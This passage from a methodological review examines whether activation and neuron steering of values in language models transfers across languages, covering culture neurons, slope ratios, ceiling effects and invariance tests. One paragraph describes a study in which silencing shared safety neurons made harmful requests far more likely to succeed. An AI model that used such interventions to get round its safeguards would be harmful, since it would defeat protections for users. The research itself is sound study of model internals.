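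The researchers then silenced each value's neurons and asked the model how strongly it supported each option in new dilemmas. In most cases, support for that value was among the four that fell most. This was a lenient test, because it would happen one time in three by chance. Neurons found with Chinese data had larger effects than those found with English data. The values also generally shared more neurons with one another in Chinese, although in Mistral, justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily in both languages, as one would expect, since the study's definition of justice includes legal fairness.

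Hu and colleagues suggest that more neurons have to be active together to process Chinese because it has richer semantics and a more flexible vocabulary. They did not measure semantic richness, and it could equally have the opposite effect, since a richer vocabulary might separate justice from the rule of law more sharply.

A simpler explanation is that Hu and colleagues used a looser cut-off for Chinese, keeping the 2 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, compared with 1.5 per cent in English. In Llama 3, that is about 9,200 neurons in Chinese and 6,900 in English. The additional Chinese neurons have higher entropy than the rest, so they are the most likely to respond to several values. The looser cut-off would therefore increase the overlap even if the two languages worked identically. It could also explain why silencing had a larger effect in Chinese, which Hu and colleagues attribute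 to the values being Chinese.

Tokenisation may also contribute. Models trained mainly on English often split Chinese text into single characters or smaller pieces. The character 国, "country", is part of both 爱国, "patriotism", and 国家, "state", which is likely to come up in dilemmas about national prosperity. A neuron that responds to this character would count towards both values without representing anything they have in common. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used the same kind of entropy score to find neurons associated with languages and concludes that script matters more than linguistic structure.

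The amount of training data is another possible cause. Mistral was trained on much less Chinese than English, so it may distinguish related values less well in Chinese. In that case, the extra overlap should be smaller in Qwen2.5 and InternLM3. If the richness of Chinese were the cause, the extra overlap should be equally large in all four models, provided the cut-offs were equal.

Some evidence suggests that the difference is not specific to values. Yamamoto and colleagues applied the entropy method to Wikipedia articles in six languages, using a single cut-off, and found 2,440 neurons specific to Chinese in Gemma-3-12B. The other five languages had between 773 and 1,157 each. Persian and Russian were among those five, so a non-Latin alphabet is not enough to produce such a large number. The result could reflect Chinese characters, tokenisation or semantics, and it reduces the need for an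 explanation based on Chinese values.

Hu and colleagues analyse the overlap between neurons for different values within each language. For steering, it matters more how many of the justice neurons found in English are also justice neurons in Chinese, which their analysis does not show. They also tried replacing their dilemmas for equality and the rule of law with material from existing bias and safety benchmarks, and silencing the resulting neurons had a much smaller effect. They take this as evidence that their own dilemmas are better, but it also suggests that two datasets about the same value can identify different neurons.

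### Where culture neurons lie

Two studies of neurons linked to culture illustrate how much the selection method matters.

| | Namazifard and Galke | Yamamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to find neurons | Cultural material in six languages | English questions about life in 16 countries |
| What the score measures | How unevenly a neuron fires across cultures | How much a neuron contributes to the right answer |
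| Main test after silencing | Predicting cultural text | Answering cultural questions |
| Where the neurons lie | Mainly upper layers | Shallow to middle layers |

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the entropy method twice, first on Wikipedia to find language neurons and then on cultural material such as proverbs, surveys and literature to find culture neurons. They removed the language neurons from the culture neurons and called the remainder, on average 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons, purely cultural. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the purely cultural neurons harmed the model's predictions of cultural text about 76 per cent as much as silencing all the culture neurons.

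This measure therefore partly separates language from culture, though perhaps less cleanly than it appears. The cultural material includes slang and dialect, which are rare in encyclopedia articles. A neuron that responds to informal German would not appear among the language neurons, so subtracting those neurons would leave it in the purely cultural group.

Yamamoto and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's effect on the answer:

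score = activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

If a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.03 to the probability of the correct answer, silencing the neuron should lower that probability by about 0.06. Neurons were excluded if they scored highly on the answer options alone or only tracked country names.

The identified neurons mattered more for knowledge than for norms and values. In Gemma-3-12B, silencing about 8,000 of them removed 67 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing on questions about everyday life, 26 per cent on questions about etiquette, and 39 per cent on predicting a country's answers to a values survey. In two other models, phi-4 and Falcon3, the survey score did not fall. Neurons specific to one country mostly affected knowledge about that country, but their effects on etiquette showed no clear pattern. An evaluator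 should therefore not assume that neurons for knowledge of Korean customs are also neurons for Korean values.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tried to reproduce the other study's results in Gemma-3-12B. Only 60 of 412 Danish neurons and 80 of 477 German ones were purely cultural, compared with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. Silencing the purely cultural neurons did little to the model's predictions, and silencing any of the sets had little effect on its results on cultural questions. The replication differed from the original study in using the instruction-tuned version of the model. The cultural questions were also in English, so they would be a weak test of neurons that act mainly on Danish or German text.

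The methods may disagree largely because they treat tokens differently. Nearly every token in a German sentence is German, but only one or two may have anything to do with German culture. A score based on how often a neuron fires is therefore higher for neurons that respond to the form of the text, which tend to lie near the input and output. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the usual version of the entropy method, which also discards neurons that are rarely active. This would exclude a neuron that fires only on the occasional mention of a wedding custom. Yamamoto and colleagues use each neuron's highest score on any token, so a single relevant word can give a neuron a high score.

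They also tried averaging the score over all tokens instead. With the same model and questions, this selected neurons mainly in the very shallow and very deep layers. Silencing them lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge from 64.2 to 59.5 per cent, whereas silencing the original set lowered it to 37.9. Changing the scoring rule alone can therefore change where in the model "culture neurons" are found. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to apply both scores to the same version of a model and the same texts, then run both tests in English and in each country's own language.

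*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the entropy method also misses neurons whose activity is positive in most languages and negative in one. The same would happen with values. A neuron that is equally active for eleven values and inactive for patriotism has an entropy of 2.40, close to the maximum of 2.48, so the method would miss it even though its inactivity identifies patriotism perfectly.

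### Why overlap is weak evidence

Even perfect lists of the neurons that carry a value in each language would not show whether the value works the same way in both. Suppose neuron A adds (1, 0) to the residual stream per unit of activation and neuron B adds (0, 1). English text about benevolence activates them at 1 and 3, so together they add (1, 3). Korean text activates them at 3 and 1, so they add (3, 1). Both languages use the same neurons, but the cosine between the two sums is only 0.6. Now suppose the Korean text instead activates neurons C and D at 1 each, and these add (1, 1) and (0, 2) per unit. Their sum is also (1, 3), so the direction is identical to the English one even though the two languages share no neurons.

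In real models, the overlap between two lists of neurons can overstate or understate how similar their functions are. The highest-scoring culture neuron that Yamamoto and colleagues found in Gemma-3-12B contributed to the correct answer on only 29 per cent of the questions they examined, and those questions covered many subjects and countries. A neuron with such varied uses could appear on both the English and the Korean list for benevolence for unrelated reasons. They also selected one set of about 8,000 neurons using questions on everyday knowledge and another using questions on etiquette. The sets shared only 1,347 neurons, about 17 per cent, yet silencing either one reduced accuracy on etiquette by a similar amount, from 55.4 per cent to 50.7 and 49.7.

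An overlap of 17 per cent is above chance, which would have produced only about 70 shared neurons. As with cosine similarity, the evaluator also needs an upper reference, which comes from running the selection on two separate halves of the English data. If the two English lists share 50 per cent of their neurons and the English and Korean lists share 45 per cent, there is little sign of a difference between the languages.

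### A matched test

A better test would compare what the neurons do. The evaluator starts with matched texts, half written first in English and half in Korean, and uses the same rule to select the same number of neurons in each language. Scoring each neuron by its strongest response in a sentence reduces the influence of tokenisation. The evaluator then forms equal groups of neurons selected only in English, only in Korean or in both, and adds a group of random neurons from the same layers. The evaluator silences or amplifies one group at a time while the model answers in both languages, and scores the answers for every value on the circle.

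*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) ran part of such a test for safety. It identified neurons that support safe behaviour both in English and in a language with less training data. Silencing these shared neurons made harmful requests much more likely to succeed in the other languages, a large effect for the number of neurons involved. A similar result for benevolence would be good evidence that English neurons can steer Korean answers. If the shared neurons did little and the neurons on only one list affected only that list's language, each language would need its own set. This is worth checking before using such neurons, because the neuron-based baseline of Xu and colleagues raised value scores in Chinese but lowered them in Russian in the same model.

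Silencing can show that both languages depend on a group of neurons, but the neurons could still have a different function in each. To test this, the evaluator can record the shared neurons' activations on an English text that expresses benevolence and insert them while the model answers a matched Korean question. If the neurons carry benevolence in both languages, the Korean answer should become more benevolent, and the other values should shift as Schwartz's circle predicts. Activations from an English text about power should have the opposite effect. If both insertions only make the Korean answer more formal or more agreeable, both languages use the neurons, but not to represent benevolence.

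## Checking that the same steering strength has the same effect in each language

Once the English and Korean material appears to concern the same value, an evaluator can run the metric test, which measures how far one unit of steering moves the answers in each language. The main result is the ratio of these two steering slopes. A ratio below 1 does not by itself show that steering is weaker in one language, because the test may be less sensitive in that language.

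### Measuring the slopes

The evaluator adds one direction, usually the English one, at the same layer and at the same series of strengths in every language. The slope for an item is the gradient of the straight line that best fits its scores:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ)(x − x̄) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where x is the score at strength α and a bar means an average. Suppose an item scores 3.0, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.6 in English at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 3.3, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4 in Korean. The slopes are 0.52 and 0.36, and the ratio of Korean to English is 0.69.

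To estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of the average slopes, the evaluator draws a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping the two versions of each item together. They recalculate the ratio and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the ratios is the uncertainty range. They should decide in advance how large a difference matters, for example anything outside 0.8 to 1.25. A range of 0.85 to 1.10 would then pass. A range of 0.55 to 1.30 would be inconclusive, because it includes both equal effects and a Korean effect little more than half the size of the English one.

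In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used graded strengths like this, but they changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They added personality traits to Llama 3.1 8B at 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, and strength correlated above 0.9 with the questionnaire score for the trait. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 with a method that adjusts neurons. The correlation measures how closely the scores follow a line, while the range depends on how steep the line is, so two languages could both have correlations of 0.9 but very different slopes. For a Korean version of the model, Sun and colleagues used only one strength, 1.4, which is enough to measure a gain in the score but not a slope.

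With activation steering, the relationship between strength and effect is often nonlinear. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the behaviour generally rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The strength at which expression peaked depended on the kind of behaviour. For a vegan persona, it also depended on how many examples were used to compute the direction, with more examples allowing higher strengths. An English direction computed from 500 examples and a Korean one from 100 could therefore peak at different strengths even if language made no difference.

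Han and colleagues' questionnaire results for the same Llama model show how a bend in the line affects comparisons between languages. At strength 2, English directions raised scores by 1.22 points in English and 1.20 in Chinese, a ratio of 0.98. At strength 4, the English gain was 1.54, but the Chinese score fell by 0.29. Someone who tested only one of these strengths would conclude either that steering transfers almost perfectly to Chinese or that it has the opposite effect there. In free-form Chinese answers, the gain was 0.34 at strength 2 and 0.35 at strength 4, so the heavily steered model may have stopped using the questionnaire's answer options properly. The evaluator should fit the line only over strengths at which the answers remain valid and coherent in both languages.

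### English directions in five languages

The most direct evidence on values comes from Han and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-7B at strength 4 along English directions for ten Schwartz values. The table gives the average gains for directions from the model's unprompted answers.

| | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire gain (six-point scale) | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
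| Ratio to English | 1 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Free-text gain (ten-point scale) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Ratio to English | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.90 |

If scores rise in a straight line up to strength 4, these are also the ratios between the slopes. In both formats, steering has about as strong an effect in Spanish and French as in English, and a weaker effect in Chinese. Scarce training data probably doesn't explain the Chinese result, since Qwen models are strong in Chinese.

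Korean is harder to interpret. Its ratio rises from 0.69 on the questionnaire to 0.90 in free text, which would normally suggest a problem with the questionnaire. But with directions from prompted answers, the ratio is higher on the questionnaire (0.80) than in free text (0.70).

Han and colleagues also amplified neurons that contribute to both the prompted and the unprompted directions. This raised the questionnaire score by 1.28 points in English and 1.50 in Korean, a Korean-to-English ratio of 1.17. If insensitive Korean items were the only reason for the ratio of 0.69, neuron steering should also have given about 0.69, unless the neurons have a much stronger effect in Korean. A ceiling on Korean scores cannot fully explain the gap either, because the prompted directions raised the Korean average by 1.95 points. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from how the unprompted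 directions work in Korean.

One component of these directions has opposite effects on English and Korean questionnaire scores. Han and colleagues isolated it by removing from each unprompted direction whatever it shared with the prompted one. Steering along the remainder raised the English score by 0.23 points and lowered the Korean score by 0.58. The difference of 0.81 points is a better measure than the ratio of −2.5, because ratios are unstable when the English gain is close to zero. In French the gain was 1.28 points, more than five times the English gain. In free text, the component raised scores in all five languages, by 0.26 points in Korean and 0.46 to 0.63 in the others. The reversal is therefore specific to the questionnaire, so it is only weak evidence that the component makes Korean answers express the values less.

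At strength 4, the effects of the components evidently do not add up, which is another reason to measure slopes at lower strengths. If they did, subtracting this component's effect from the total would leave the gain from the part that the two kinds of direction share, which comes to 1.63 in English and 1.87 in Korean. The shared part is a copy of the prompted direction, shortened by the same factor in every language, so it should produce a similar fraction of the prompted gain in each. Subtraction instead gives 67 per cent in English, 96 per cent in Korean and 31 per cent in French. Averaging over ten values could cause some mismatch, but hardly this much.

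The Korean result also depends heavily on the model. The table gives questionnaire gains for the seven models that Han and colleagues tested. The figures for Llama and the smallest Qwen model are for a steering strength of 2.

| Model | English gain | Korean gain | Ratio | Ratio with prompted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
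| Qwen3-14B | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.86 | 1.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.22 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | −1.61 | −2.01 | −2.45 |

A ratio measured on one model clearly can't be assumed to hold for another. The largest model is the only one that responds more in Korean than in English. This fits the idea that larger models share more between languages, but Gemma does much better than Qwen3-8B at a similar size. In the smallest model, four kinds of direction and three groups of neurons all lowered the Korean score by 1.4 to 1.6 points. Such a uniform drop looks more like general disruption than a reversal of ten different values. Adding a random direction of the same length would test this, since disruption should cause a similar drop.

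The choice of layer may also favour English. Han and colleagues chose the layer for each value by its effect on answers to the questionnaire itself, and the example searches they show are in English. Choosing the layer on separate items, with equal weight for every language, would be fairer.

### How a ceiling imitates unequal slopes

Across values and models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between the baseline and the gain for unprompted directions, and −0.74 for prompted ones. They interpret this as a ceiling effect, which is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The gain is the steered score minus the baseline, so a baseline that is too high by chance makes the gain too small. If baselines and steered scores were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be −0.71 even without a ceiling.

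C-Voices, Xu and colleagues' collection of dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, has a clearer example. The dilemmas are in Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. For each language, the researchers used 12,000 dilemmas to find directions and 2,400 for testing. They steered four models and reported the gains in four of the languages. Each model rated how closely the option that upholds the value resembled its own choice. The table gives the average ratings for Mistral-7B on a scale up to 100, and the last column treats these ratings as percentages and converts them to log-odds.

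| Language | Baseline | Gain | Share of remaining room | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.55 | 19.85 | 54% | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 79.55 | 10.21 | 50% | 0.81 |
| English | 88.06 | 3.50 | 29% | 0.39 |
| Russian | 91.36 | 1.82 | 21% | 0.26 |

The gain shrinks as the baseline rises. Steering appears to be 5.7 times as strong in Chinese as in English when measured in points, but 2.7 times as strong in log-odds. If the English score had risen by 1.06 in log-odds, as the Chinese score did, it would have gone from 88.1 to 95.5, a gain of 7.4 points. About three quarters of the gap between the two gains would therefore have appeared even if steering had been equally strong in log-odds. The rest may be a real difference, or log-odds may not be quite the right correction for an average of ratings.

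For Qwen3-8B, the correction removes almost all of the difference. Its ratings rose by 5.56 points in Chinese and 3.21 in English, a ratio of 1.73, but the ratio is only 1.03 when the gains are measured in log-odds. Xu and colleagues also had the model choose between an option that upholds the value and one that violates it. On this test the baselines were almost identical, at 62.6 per cent in Chinese and 62.7 in English, and the model gained 5.57 points in Chinese and 7.31 in English. The model therefore appears more steerable in Chinese on the raw ratings, about equally steerable in both languages on the corrected ratings, and less steerable in Chinese on the choices.

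The choices are the better measure here because neither language is near a ceiling, but the option that upholds the value is always option A, and Xu and colleagues do not report swapping the order. Any steering that made the model favour the letter A would therefore raise support for all twelve values. The rating task avoids this problem by showing only one option, but that option always upholds the value, so a general increase in agreement would raise every score. These biases probably don't explain the whole effect, since steering also improved accuracy on five of seven values in ValuePrism, an existing English benchmark with a different format. A comparison between languages could still be wrong if the preference for A were stronger in some languages than in others.

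The source of the directions also matters. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues applied directions from Chinese text to five other languages, and ratings improved in all of them. They do not state whether the main results in the four languages used each language's own directions or the Chinese ones. If each language used its own, those results show how steerable the values are in each language, but not whether one intervention has the same effect everywhere. The transfer experiment is closer to a metric test, although a consistent improvement does not establish that the effects are equal in size.

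The reported gain from steering Llama in Russian with a sparse autoencoder also needs correcting before it is used. Adding the gain of 24.69 points to the baseline of 81.69 gives about 106, on a scale that should stop at 100. The study's reported gain of 18.12 points for its own method in the same setting is also suspect, because it depends on the same baseline.

### Averages over several values

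A difference between languages can come from a single value. In Qwen3-8B's choices, the average gain over the twelve values was 9.29 points in Japanese and 7.31 in English, a ratio of 1.27. Support for the rule of law rose by 29.15 points in Japanese but only 8.48 in English, though the baselines were almost the same. Without that value, the averages are 7.5 and 7.2, and the ratio falls to 1.04.

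The Japanese questions about the rule of law do not seem unusually sensitive to steering, since the three other methods Xu and colleagues tried on them raised support by 6.6 to 8.0 points. The large gain is specific to their own method, so the direction it uses for the rule of law is the first thing to check. A language's average can also rise when steering fails on one value. The Chinese average rose by 5.57 points even though support for freedom fell by 0.17 in Chinese. Support for freedom rose by 3.75 to 5.55 points in the other three languages.

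Xu and colleagues conclude that language matters less than the choice of model, because a method that works in one language generally works in the others. That is reasonable if "works" means the average goes up. For a metric test, the evaluator should report a slope for every value in every language, because a user who asks about freedom in Chinese does not benefit from gains on other values.

### When equal strengths are unequal doses

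The same α can be a larger intervention in one language than in another. Most components of a language model rescale the residual stream before reading it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation:

relative dose = α |v| / |h|

Suppose the steering vector has a length of 12 and activations have an average length of 60 in English and 80 in Korean. The relative dose, which is the vector's length divided by the average activation length, is 0.20 in English and 0.15 in Korean, a ratio of 0.75. If the Korean steering slope is also 75 per cent of the English one, the difference in activation size may explain the entire gap. An evaluator can check this by repeating the test with equal relative doses. Testing with equal values of α shows what happens if a developer uses the same setting in every language, and testing with equal relative doses helps explain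 why. Whether to recalibrate the strength for each language is a deployment decision.

Conditional steering can also make the dose differ between languages. Xu and colleagues intervene only where the cosine between the current activation and the value direction is above 0.1. If activations pass this threshold at 90 per cent of positions in Chinese and 60 per cent in Russian, the average dose is a third smaller in Russian at the same α. The evaluator should record how often the intervention happens in each language, or turn off the condition for the test.

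Xu and colleagues also set α to 1 for every language after trying strengths up to 5 in Chinese, where scores dropped sharply above 1. Scores in other languages may peak at a different strength. If Russian scores peaked at 2, a comparison at 1 would compare Chinese at its peak with Russian before its peak.

### Separating the shared part of a direction

If several languages represent a property in the same way, the average of their directions should steer well. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* tested this for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages. Four models continued plain image captions, and another model judged how often the continuations contained the intended figure of speech. Across 408 comparisons, directions from other languages raised the rate from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent. The rate rose significantly in 233 comparisons and fell significantly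 in six.

The researchers then split each language's own direction, v, into two parts. They averaged the directions from the other languages and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gives m. Then

v = (v · m) m + r

where r is the remainder, the part of v at right angles to the average. They also scaled r to a length of 1 and steered along v, m and r at the same strength. The table gives the percentage of continuations from Qwen3-8B with the intended figure of speech.

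| Language | Unsteered | Own direction | Mean of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Across the four models, the mean did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 averages, and the remainder did worse than the language's own direction in all 24. In English and Spanish, almost all of the effect seems to come from what the languages share, but in Italian the remainder worked better than the mean.

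Noise may explain some of the mean's success. Averaging several directions cancels many of their errors, so the mean could beat a language's own direction simply because it uses more examples. This is likely for German, whose directions for metaphor and irony came from 200 examples each, compared with up to 500 in other languages. A fairer test would use as many examples for the language's own direction as for the mean. Noise also puts the remainder, r, at a disadvantage. If v and m have a cosine of 0.9, r has a length of only 0.44, and scaling it to 1 magnifies its noise 2.3 times.

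The shared part may also be less specific than it appears. In English and Chinese, averages of the directions for other figures of speech raised the rate too. The directions may therefore include a general contrast between expressive writing and image captions.

The mean direction for a value such as benevolence is useful because it favours no single language. The evaluator can steer English and Korean along this mean and compare the slopes of effect against steering strength, then repeat the test with what remains of each language's own direction after the mean is subtracted. If the slopes match along the mean and steering along either remainder has little effect, one direction is probably enough for both languages. A mean direction for power can serve as a control.

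The Bengali results show that a weak response to steering can have causes other than the direction. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised the rate of figures of speech in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but directions from those languages lowered the Bengali rate by 0.6 points. When told to use figures of speech in Bengali, the model did so only 20.8 per cent of the time. Ministral-3-8B did so 61.1 per cent of the time, and directions from each of the other languages raised its Bengali rate by 4.4 to 8.7 points. Before attributing a small slope to a value direction, an evaluator should check whether a plain instruction can produce the value in that language.

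### Distance between languages

Steering may transfer less well between languages that the model represents less similarly. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors that move a language's activations closer to English ones, to improve accuracy on tasks such as mathematics. A vector trained for one language worked better on another when the model represented the two similarly. In Llama 2, French, German, Italian and Spanish were close to English, while Thai, Bengali and Telugu were further away.

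This supports the general idea, but only indirectly for values. A vector that moves Spanish towards English mainly has to correct the difference between the two languages, whereas a value direction should not change that difference. Mahmoud and colleagues also chose the language pairs for their similarity, so the results are weaker evidence about distant pairs. For refusal, sharing looks strong among languages the models are well trained on and weak for some low-resource ones.

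A language's distance from English at best partly predicts its steering slope. Steering had a stronger effect in Korean than in English in Qwen2.5-32B, but the unprompted directions had almost no effect in Korean in Qwen3-8B, although both models were tested with the same languages and questionnaire. An evaluator could plot each language's slope ratio against the similarity of its activations to English ones, but with only five languages, a single unusual result could create or remove the pattern.

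### Variation within one language

Steering is unreliable even in English, so a difference between languages should be compared with the differences within one language. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering that works on average can have no effect on some questions and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

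Changing how the steering direction is extracted can alter the effect as much as changing the language. At strength 5, Han and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire score by 2.41 points with the usual difference in means, and by 1.72 points with a direction from a classifier trained on the same activations. The ratio of these gains is 0.71, close to the 0.69 between Korean and English. A direction taken from only the first five tokens of each answer achieved 86 per cent of the full gain, while one taken from five tokens in the middle achieved 5 per cent.

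To interpret the ratio of the Korean slope to the English slope, the evaluator needs to know how much the English slope varies across versions of the test and extractions of the steering direction. If the ratios between English slopes range from 0.7 to 1.4, a Korean ratio of 0.69 from one translation and one direction is unremarkable. If they all lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the same Korean ratio is strong evidence of a difference.

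Some of the variation can be predicted before steering. In the 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples gave similar directions and when the positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.05). Both findings can hold if reliability depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the examples, since Bas and Novak measured only the gap. If the Korean pairs give less consistent directions than the English pairs, the evaluator should expect a less reliable effect in Korean and collect more examples before comparing slopes.

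The average slope should also come with the share of items that move the wrong way. Suppose every English item has a slope of 0.50. A Korean average of 0.35 could mean that every item has a slope of 0.35, or that 85 per cent of the items have a slope of 0.50 and the other 15 per cent have a slope of −0.50. Increasing the steering strength in Korean would bring the average effect up to the English level in both cases, but in the second it would also push the reversed items further in the wrong direction.

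## Checking that baselines and thresholds carry over between languages

The metric test compares changes in a score, while the scalar test concerns the score itself. An evaluator needs the scalar test before claiming that an unsteered model is more benevolent in English than in Korean, or before using the same cut-off in both languages. For example, Xie and colleagues found that extraversion scores were higher in Russian than in English by an average of 8.2 per cent of the maximum. The models may have been more extraverted in Russian, or the Russian questions may draw higher ratings from an equally extraverted respondent.

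### Why a different baseline proves little

If the metric test has shown that the loading λ is the same in both languages, then

difference in baselines = difference in intercepts + λ × difference in level

A gap between English and Korean scores can come from a difference in the intercepts or in the model's actual level of the value, but only unequal intercepts violate scalar invariance. If a model really is less benevolent in Korean, a questionnaire that shows this can still be scalar invariant. Equal baseline scores don't establish invariance either, because a higher level in one language can offset a lower intercept.

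Steering cannot distinguish between the two causes, because it adds the same amount to the score whatever the intercept is. The 25-point gap between Mistral's Chinese and English baselines on C-Voices, for instance, could have either cause. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), a study of Chinese and English questionnaires, likewise compares answers item by item but does not treat the differences as item bias, because the comparison makes no adjustment for the underlying trait.

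### Checks that separate level from scale

For this test, an anchor item needs an equal intercept across languages as well as an equal loading. Suppose two anchor items score 0.1 lower in Korean and a third item scores 0.9 lower. If all the loadings are 1, the model's level is 0.1 lower in Korean and the third item's intercept is 0.8 lower. Dhar and colleagues used an anchor method with the same logic on mathematics questions, without assuming that models are equally able in every language. An evaluator of values likewise need not assume that the model is equally benevolent in both languages.

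Surveys of people provide few ready-made reference points. Scalar invariance failed in every family of Schwartz's values, and *GYROval* notes a similar failure for the index of emancipative values it is based on. Only the pro-choice part of that index was comparable across countries.

A tendency to agree can raise all the scores in one language, including the anchors' scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a test of three models in which this tendency reached 1.5 scale points. Reversed items help with this too, under the same assumptions as for slopes. Suppose a benevolence item and its reverse score 4.5 and 2.9 in English, and 4.8 and 3.4 in Korean. On the first item alone, the model looks 0.3 points more benevolent in Korean. Taking half the difference between the two items cancels the tendency to agree and gives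 0.8 in English and 0.7 in Korean, so the apparent advantage disappears.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) shows why a second instrument should differ from the first in more than language. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale, four times each in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic score moved right, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, although some of those models were almost tied.

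The researchers then repeated the test with new machine translations. The new Spanish version had different wording for 55 of the 62 statements, yet the shifts were nearly the same. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few statements, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on a few statements. The official translations are therefore not the main cause of the shifts. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but the size of particular shifts changed, and sometimes their direction did too. A shift that remains after retranslation but reverses on another questionnaire is poor evidence that the model's politics differ between languages.

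The evaluator can also keep the question fixed and change only the language the model reasons in. If the baseline changes, the translation of the question cannot be the cause.

### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used this check on moral judgement in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models judged every dilemma in English and in Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other. Four more models judged only the versions where the dilemma and the reasoning were in the same language. The baseline is how often a model decides that the dilemma's author was in the wrong.

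On the Reddit dilemmas, the 13 models gave that verdict about six percentage points less often when everything was in Chinese. In the nine models with results for all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language, changing the reasoning language moved the rate by an average of 7.16 points, and changing the dilemma language moved it by 3.46. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were similar, at 6.88 and 3.34. Averages calculated from the study's table of per-model results are larger on the Reddit dilemmas, at about 11.3 and 7.2 points. By that calculation, the reasoning language still has the larger effect, but by less than the reported factor of two.

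Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the percentage of Reddit authors it judged to be in the wrong.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Changing the language of the dilemma moves the rate by less than three points, while changing the instruction moves it by more than 20. Poor translation of the dilemmas cannot explain the larger effect. The language of reasoning may not explain it either, because Ernie followed the instruction to reason in English about Chinese dilemmas only 37 per cent of the time. The instruction also described the model as a native speaker of the language, and Ernie may have been responding to that. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90 per cent of the time, the average effects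 were much closer, at 5.17 points for the language of reasoning and 3.54 for the language of the dilemma.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the effect of identity by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12 to 33 per cent. The test used only 30 dilemmas, so it is rough evidence that identity is part of the explanation. The length of the reasoning may also play a part, since the Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as the English.

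To find out what changed in the judgements, the researchers had five models score each dilemma on considerations such as care, loyalty and purity. They then fitted

log-odds of "in the wrong" = β₀ + Σ β(d) × score on consideration d

Here β₀ is the model's general severity and corresponds to an intercept. Each β(d) is the weight of one consideration and corresponds to a loading. Between languages, the order of the weights stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but β₀ often shifted. Ernie's β₀ fell from 0.22 with everything in English to −0.94 with everything in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their moral priorities and apply them more leniently.

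That would be close to a failure of scalar invariance alone. However, metric invariance requires the weights to be equal in size, and a rank correlation compares only their order. The weight on purity became more negative in Chinese in all nine models, and in Grok-4 it went from −0.07 to −0.32. The scoring models also agreed least on purity, so this change may be a measurement problem. Even if the weights were equal, a lower β₀ could mean that the model condemns less or that it uses the word "wrong" only for worse behaviour.

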